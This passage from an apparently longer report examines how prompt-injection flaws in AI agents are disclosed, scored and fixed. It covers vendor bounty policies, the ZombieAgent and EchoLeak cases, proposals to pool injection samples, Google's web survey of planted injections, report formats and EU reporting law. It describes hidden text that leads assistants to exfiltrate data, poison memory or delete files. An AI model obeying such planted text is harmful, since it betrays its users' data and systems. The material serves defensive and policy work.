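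The $100 paid for a flaw rated 9.4 is the amount Anthropic's current policy gives for reports that lead to a documentation change, though it looks absurdly low for such a severe flaw. Documentation is a defensible remedy when operators choose which text reaches the agent, because they need to know which choices are dangerous. It does little for an operator who set up the tool months ago and has no reason to reread the documentation.

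Vendors do change what they accept as a vulnerability report. Johann Rehberger, another security researcher, got Claude to upload a user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic now treats such flaws as reportable and urges users to monitor the feature or disable its access.

### ZombieAgent and the missing description of a fix

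On 16 December 2025 OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT that the security firm Radware had named ZombieAgent. ChatGPT can connect to outside services such as Gmail, and Radware found that hidden text in an email could give it instructions when the user asked it to read the message. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, an attacker could make ChatGPT send out data, either before the user saw any content or after the user uploaded a malicious file. The attacker could also store instructions in ChatGPT's memory or use the victim's mailbox to spread the attack. Radware reported that OpenAI did not explain how it had fixed the problem.

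According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw in 2024 that combined prompt injection with a way of hiding data in invisible characters, and it also did not disclose the details of the repair. Customers of a hosted assistant cannot inspect the repair, which may be a new filter, a retrained model or a removed feature.

Radware's attack should fail every time if OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from contacting outside addresses that an attacker chooses, but a reworded version might get past a retrained filter. A customer who repeats Radware's test and sees it fail learns little without knowing which change OpenAI made.

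If the memory attack stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory before 16 December, a fix that only blocks new emails could leave it in place. Users needed to know whether OpenAI had removed such instructions or whether they should check their saved memories themselves.

A useful notice could include the kind of control that changed, the dates of exposure, the data and tools the attacker could reach, and anything users should inspect or delete. If the fix is a filter or a model change, the vendor could add the attack's success rate before and after the fix and the number of attempts used to measure each rate. These figures would show customers that the risk had fallen without implying that it had been eliminated.

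OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to publish the filter's details or Radware's exact text. Attackers can study a filter's rules to find wording that passes, and Meged described Anthropic's patches as guides to where to look next. A published success rate would also go out of date when the model changes. These reasons don't extend to whether a vendor changed a filter instead of removing a tool, because an attacker would gain little from reading this and would discover it by trying.

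### How scope rules shape the public record

When a vendor rejects a report as out of scope, the researcher has little reason to delay publishing it, which is why Russell's four findings and Tenable's file-name flaw are public. Readers then get the researcher's account but usually no official record of the affected versions.

Accepting a report can keep a flaw hidden for longer. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, but it works less well when the vendor then publishes nothing. None of the three vendors that paid Guan issued an advisory or a CVE identifier, so a company running an older version of their tools would have had to find his own account to learn of the flaws.

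The requirement to show harm also affects how people describe a flaw. A finder who wants a report to qualify at Microsoft or Google writes about stolen data, and the vendor's record may then omit the planted text that made the theft possible, as the record for the Copilot Studio flaw did.

Vendors mostly handle jailbreaks outside the public disclosure system. Anthropic takes reports by email or through its model safety programme, and OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. There are good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak, and a model developer can learn from one without disclosing it. But outsiders cannot tell how many reports vendors receive or how many lead to a change.

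It can also be unclear which company should receive a report. Microsoft tells finders to report flaws in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, and under its former policy Anthropic asked them to report a flaw affecting several AI services to each one separately. A finder may not know which model an application uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or name the models they depend on and point to the right policy. In their sample, 48% of model providers addressed AI in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. The companies closest to the harness, where several of the best repairs are possible, are therefore less likely to have invited these reports.

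Both Microsoft and Anthropic limit rewards for variants of a problem they are already working on. Microsoft may decline to pay for patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic notes in its policy that it is preparing a more holistic fix for bypasses of Claude Code's command permission prompt, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them. These policies answer part of Meged's objection to paying for one bypass at a time, but they could also discourage finders from reporting a variant that the broad fix will miss. Neither company gives an end date for its exclusion. Still, customers can learn from Anthropic's note that a control they rely on has a general weakness that is not yet fixed, which they could not have learned from a CVE record for a single bypass.

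## Proposals for a different disclosure process

Vendors differ on which injections count, but nearly all ask the finder to report privately and wait. The security researcher Michael Bargury objected to this in an April 2025 essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, arguing that private reports of individual injections protect hardly anyone. A vendor can block one prompt, but attackers will find another, often on the same day. When the vendor then calls the problem fixed, customers stop worrying about what an attacker could make their agent do.

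Bargury traces the danger to a trade-off that the vendor chose, in which the more an agent can do for its user, the more it can do for whoever hijacks it. He places OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use among the more powerful agents, which people use at their own risk. Customers can't judge that risk without vivid examples of what goes wrong, and vendors have less reason to hold back a feature if those examples stay private.

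Bargury wants the industry to handle prompt injections as it handles malware. When researchers find a new virus, they publicly share its hash as soon as they can. The hash is a short code computed from the file that lets security software recognise other copies. They don't report each virus to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. Bargury still sees a use for private disclosure, since vendors sometimes make risky decisions without realising it, but he thinks such reports should concern "the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt".

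### Sharing injections as malware samples

Bargury's premise is that nobody can fix prompt injection. Gavish (2026), of Google, makes a similar point in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that engineers can't solve indirect injection once and move on. The experiments with CaMeL and with trained models support this for the model itself, but a harness can still rule out particular consequences.

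In the case of EchoLeak, blocking the one email that Aim's researchers wrote would have achieved little, as Bargury says, but Microsoft could close the Teams relay. If Aim had published in January 2025, every Copilot customer would have been exposed to a working method of stealing data for about four months. Aim's private report protected people, and it met Bargury's condition because it described how Copilot's parts fitted together.

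Sharing the texts themselves would help defenders train classifiers. Ravia complained that there are few good collections of real injections for this purpose. A company choosing between two agents could also test both on the shared samples. After an attack like ZombieAgent, which could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, administrators could search old mail to find out whether anyone had sent them the text.

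Hashes are less useful against injections than against malware. Criminals often send the same malware file to many victims, so defenders can use its hash to recognise copies. An attacker can easily reword an injection for each recipient, and a hash of the original would match none of the new versions. Defenders would need the text itself or a good description of the trick. Attackers could use that text, whereas a hash is useless to them.

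How much attackers would gain from publication depends on the attack text. A text that works only through one product's relay is useless once the vendor closes that relay. But some strategies in Gray Swan's public competition worked on models from several developers, and publishing one of those would expose products whose makers had never heard of it. A pool that gave vetted defenders immediate access, with a public description later, would keep most of the benefit of publication. The pool would also need a variety of attacks, because experiments in the PIPETTE paper suggest that training a model on many rewordings of one trick does little to protect it from other tricks.

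### Injections on the open web

If attackers readily copied published injections, the copies should appear in the places that agents read. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for them in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers searched for common phrases, such as those telling an AI to ignore its instructions. They then had Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and checked the results by hand.

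Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote injections to discuss them. This is a small problem for Bargury's proposal, because an open library of samples would add more such pages, and an agent that visited one might follow the instructions quoted there.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, and some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over rivals. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages had instructions for stealing data, and several had instructions for the assistant to delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and attributed most of them to individuals running experiments or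 playing pranks.

The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages, so the group could have grown from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Google saw no significant use of the data theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This is some evidence for Bargury's position, since a year of publication had not led attackers on the open web to adopt the prompts. It is equally good evidence for coordinated disclosure, because researchers often published after the vendor had fixed the flaw, when the prompts no longer worked.

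Neither side can rely much on Google's search. Google looked for familiar phrases in Common Crawl, which excludes private mail, calendars and most social media. Aim wrote its EchoLeak email to read like an ordinary request to a colleague, so the search would probably have missed it. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are now more useful targets and attackers can automate their work.

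### What goes into a flaw report

Bargury demands that reports describe an agent's architecture, but this does not settle what a finder should write down. Two groups have proposed report formats, and both start by replacing "vulnerability" with a broader term.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This second definition resembles the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability but is not limited to security policies. Under both definitions, bias in a hiring model can count as a flaw even if no attacker is involved.

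Cattell and colleagues' template has four parts:

- the vendor, the system and the person reporting;
- a description of the flaw, including whether it is a one-off error or a systematic one;
- an explanation of how the behaviour contradicts the system's model card;
- a set of sample inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced.

A model card describes a model and its intended uses. Cattell and colleagues want it to also serve as a kind of contract. In the intent section, the vendor would state what the whole system is for, with measurable targets where possible. In the scope section, it would list known problems that it has no intention or ability to resolve within a year. For example, a company that told customers its assistant would not send their files to strangers would have to accept a report showing that it did.

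The contract's value depends on what the vendor writes in it. In one of the paper's example scope statements, the product is a language model with no protections and prompt injections are out of scope. That is fair for a bare model that developers will build on, but an agent's maker could use the same statement. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues propose that if enough customers use a general-purpose model for something its card does not mention, that use comes into scope, but they do not set the threshold.

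They also expect disputes about statistical evidence. A spam filter is expected to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is much less useful than a report of a reliable way past the filter. The vendor may therefore reject a report because its samples are too few or biased. A finder who disagrees could appeal to independent adjudicators, who could examine the vendor's confidential data and settle the matter without a public dispute. Organisers tried much of this at the DEF CON conference in 2024, where, according to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistical reports, and an independent panel handled disputes.

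Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. The shortest form that finders had to fill in had seven fields and the longest had 53. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations.

Most forms had a field for the model's name and left the rest to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, how the user reached the model (through a website, a programming interface or somebody else's product) and the user's location, because laws differ. Recipients wanted to know whether the finder had already published or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

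FLARE-AI, the researchers' own system, is a website that produces one report for many recipients. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they must report to the authorities instead. Their answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in about 30.

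The survey suggests that a form might collect steps for reliably reproducing the problem and how often it occurs. It does not list the number of successes in a stated number of attempts, which an assessor of a prompt injection needs most. Longpre and colleagues have tested the form by having security researchers report flaws they had found earlier, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

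### Who hears about a flaw in a shared model

Several vendors may have the same problem because they built on the same model. Currently, the finder has to identify them and fill in a form for each. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw.

When a report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending it to the developer, security teams, coordinators and incident databases, and the reporter chooses among them. FLARE-AI then sends the report in a machine-readable format. The website keeps no copy, which lowers the risk that attackers will break in and collect details of unrepaired flaws.

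CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is one of the recipients. The institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) already discussed what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Its definition of vulnerability covers behaviours as well as faulty code, as the CVE Program's does now.

CERT/CC has found that finders seldom look beyond the product they are examining. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes Lauren McIlvenny, the institute's technical director of threat analysis, who says that a reporter may spot a problem in one system without checking whether other vendors and integrators "share the same structural weakness". Reports therefore often reach only one vendor. Once a report arrives in VINCE, the case-handling platform,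 CERT/CC staff and the institute's AI security response team can check for the same weakness elsewhere and contact the other companies.

Coordination doesn't have to wait for a CVE identifier. In an older case, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way to bypass Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the flaw, although according to Cattell and colleagues it never received a CVE. A note like this can name several vendors, describe a weakness they share and stay open while some of them work on a fix. A CVE record for one product does none of these things well.

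Coordination through CERT/CC has practical limits. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts did. CERT/CC also can't require vendors to reveal which models they use or to fix anything. Carnegie Mellon's article, which promotes a system its staff helped build, gives no figures for how many AI cases CERT/CC has coordinated or how they ended.

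### Permission to test

A finder also needs assurance that the vendor won't sue. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise, or a legal rule, that protects researchers who act in good faith and follow the stated conditions. US copyright law forbids bypassing technical protections, with exemptions for some security research. Longpre and colleagues describe these exemptions as limited. Cattell and colleagues call for people who study AI models to have protection similar to that of security researchers.

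A flaw in a shared model makes this harder, because each company's promise binds only that company. Permission from a model's developer to test the model doesn't extend to a recruitment agency's assistant that uses it. Confidentiality rules can also be a problem, because a finder who strictly followed Anthropic's could not warn another vendor whose product had the same flaw. A clause allowing finders to tell affected vendors and a recognised coordinator would fix this, with little downside for Anthropic.

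Longpre and colleagues admit that better forms don't settle who is liable. FLARE-AI lets people download a report without identifying themselves, but anonymity is a poor substitute for legal protection because vendors often need to ask the finder questions, and they need to know whom to pay if they offer a bounty.

### One injection in three agents

A hypothetical case shows how the proposals would fit together. A researcher finds that text planted in a PDF can make an accounts assistant built on model A send files to an outside address. The same text works on a recruitment assistant built on model A, and sometimes on a research assistant built on model B. Each product comes from a different company.

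She tried 40 wordings and chose the one that worked best. Those trials can't establish its success rate, because the best of 40 was probably also lucky. So she runs the chosen text 50 more times on each product, using her own accounts and invented files. She also runs 50 trials on each product with the planted text removed from the PDF. No assistant sends anything in those runs, so the planted text causes the sending.

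| Agent | Model | Successes in 50 tries | 95% range | Repair | Successes in 50 tries after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | A | 18 (36%) | 24% to 50% | Harness holds files until the user approves | 0 |
| Recruitment | A | 15 (30%) | 19% to 44% | Classifier checks incoming documents | 1 |
| Research | B | 4 (8%) | 3% to 19% | New version of model B | 0 |

The range covers the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results of 50 tries. The higher rates on model A suggest that it follows the text more readily than model B, but the three harnesses also differ. To separate the two causes, she tests each model on the PDF outside any product, with a dummy mail tool, and attaches the results for the model developers.

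**Recipients.** She reports that nobody has suffered harm yet but that an attacker could use the flaw. She lists the dates of her tests, the version numbers she can see, and the two conditions for the attack, which are that the assistant reads outside documents and can send files. The report goes to the three companies, the developer of model A and CERT/CC. The research company doesn't say which model it uses, so she marks the model as unknown. CERT/CC asks the company in confidence which model it uses, then adds the developer of model B to the recipients. It also asks both developers to warn other customers whose agents meet the two conditions, because she doesn't know who those customers are and can't warn them herself.

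The recruitment company rejects the researcher's report because its policy, like OpenAI's, requires an attack to work at least half the time. Under Cattell and colleagues' proposal, she could appeal to a panel of adjudicators. The company might argue that her sample is biased because she picked her most successful wording. The objection fails here because an attacker would pick the best wording too, though it would be a good one against a claim that a hiring model is unfair, where the typical case matters. The adjudicators rule in her favor, and the company adds a classifier. Without such a panel, she would have to rely on CERT/CC to persuade the company, or publish her findings.

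**Embargo.** Everyone agrees to wait 90 days before publishing, the period that researchers gave OpenAI in a case that Cattell and colleagues cite. The accounts company finishes its repair in ten days. Publishing the details then would show attackers how to target the other two, so it tells its customers only that outgoing files now need approval. The parties also agree to publish early if somebody starts using the attack or reveals it.

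On day 90 CERT/CC publishes a note that names the three products and both models and gives the conditions for the attack, the dates of exposure, the type of repair and the figures in the table. The vendors and CERT/CC keep the planted text private. Each product gets its own CVE identifier, because each company could repair its product independently, and the note links the three records. Bargury would get the public account of risky designs that he wants, but three months later than he would like.

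**Retest.** The two zeros in the last column have different meanings. Model A still asks to send the file in 17 of the accounts assistant's 50 runs, but the harness holds every request. The company can test that rule without the model. The research assistant has no such rule. If the old rate of 8% still applied, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be

0.92^50 = 0.015

or 1.5%, so the rate has almost certainly fallen. But a true rate of nearly 6% could still produce 50 failures about one time in 20. The recruitment assistant's single success is compatible with anything from about 0.4% to 10%, and its classifier may have learned to recognise little more than this one text. CERT/CC therefore tries several new wordings on both.

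Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the samples and rerunning them periodically, because a problem fixed in one version of a model can return in the next. Six months later, the developer of model B releases an update, and the old text succeeds in 6 of 50 runs on the research assistant. The automated test alerts the company, which adds the new dates of exposure to its CVE record. In the ordinary process, nobody would have rerun the test because the case was closed.

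The procedure takes hundreds of runs and six organisations' time for one PDF. That effort is reasonable for agents that handle payrolls and job applications, but vendors could not repeat it for every injection somebody finds. Most successful wordings would have to go into a shared pool of samples, as Bargury suggests, and only those that reveal a new combination of access and tools would get a full report.

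### A numbering authority for agents, or another set of numbers

The note in this example must link three CVE records because no identifier covers their common cause. One response is to make someone in the CVE Program responsible for agents. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reported that the alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices, had become a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Its initial scope covers only its own software tools, so it is not yet a numbering authority for agents. The alliance is organising work with existing CNAs on coordinating the handling of flaws in agents and on gaps in the CVE system.

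Even with a wider scope, the alliance would have limited power, because vendors that are CNAs would still decide first about their own products. It could not overrule OpenAI's decision that the Codex finding needed no identifier. It could do more for small companies that have no CNA of their own, and its staff would get practice at telling a harness flaw from a model's general tendency to follow planted text.

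Cattell and colleagues instead propose a separate list for flaws in AI models, Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), which could include biased outputs and other failures that the CVE Program doesn't accept. Its entries would depend on what the developer promises in each model's card. The main objection is that a separate list would split the record. EchoLeak, for example, might have a CVE identifier for the Teams relay and a CFE identifier for the model following the instructions in the email. Scanners that read only CVE records would miss the CFE entry, and a researcher counting prompt injections in only one list would get the wrong total. The AI Vulnerability Database and the AI Incident Database already keep separate collections.

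The history of the CWE catalogue partly supports Cattell and colleagues. It took shape years after CVE began in 1999 and, by their account, absorbed several earlier efforts, so separate lists can merge later. But the two recent Agentforce attacks, PipeLeak and SalesBleed, show how quickly customers lose track when nobody links one finding to another.

Longpre and colleagues design their reports to work with CVE, CWE, the AI Vulnerability Database and CERT/CC's system. This saves the finder work, but each database may still give the same flaw its own number. It would be better to keep CVE identifiers for products and create new identifiers only for shared causes, which several CVE records could cite. The three ReLeak records could then point to one entry for Copilot's failure to separate outside text from instructions, and that entry could stay open after Microsoft had closed all three routes.

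### What the law requires

All of these proposals are voluntary. EU and US law mostly requires organisations to have a way of receiving reports. US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up a disclosure process. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of manufacturers of software and connected devices, but most of its obligations begin only in December 2027.

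The exception is Article 14, on reporting to the authorities, which applies from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a "corrective or mitigating measure" becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do. The duty also covers products already on the market.

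Whether an exploited injection falls under Article 14 depends on three definitions, including that of a vulnerability, which is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" is a fairly good description of an agent that follows planted text, and the Act has no exception for problems that nobody can patch. The reference to mitigating measures also suits injection, because a vendor can complete its final report after adding an approval step or a classifier.

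Active exploitation means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on her own accounts doesn't count, so EchoLeak would not have triggered the duty, since nobody is known to have used it maliciously. The duty also applies only if the vendor knows about the attack. The vendor may have little evidence if the attacker's text reads like an ordinary request and the data leaves through a permitted service. David C's advice to log failed tool calls would help here.

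The hardest question is whether the agent is a covered product. Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer, so it probably qualifies. A service that people use only through a browser probably doesn't, because the Act covers a manufacturer's remote processing only where a product needs it to perform one of its functions. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers but appears inside installed programs such as Word and Outlook, which could bring it within the Act. A manufacturer might therefore have to report an attack that uses a planted email if it succeeds in an installed program, but not if the same email succeeds on a website.

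Other laws cover part of that gap. If an injection exposes personal data, EU data protection law requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. When an assistant leaks data, that organisation is usually the customer, who depends on the vendor to find out what happened. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), so few agents are likely to come under that article before then.

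A vendor that has to report under several of these laws cannot use FLARE-AI to file those reports. Longpre and colleagues built it to help finders, vendors and databases coordinate. It doesn't prepare submissions for regulators, though some of the bodies that receive FLARE-AI reports can forward them. The 24-hour deadline could also disrupt an embargo. Suppose the accounts company learned on day 5, before its repair was ready, that an attacker had used the planted PDF against its assistant. It would have to notify the authorities by day 6 and tell affected users about the risk, while the recruitment company was still disputing the report.
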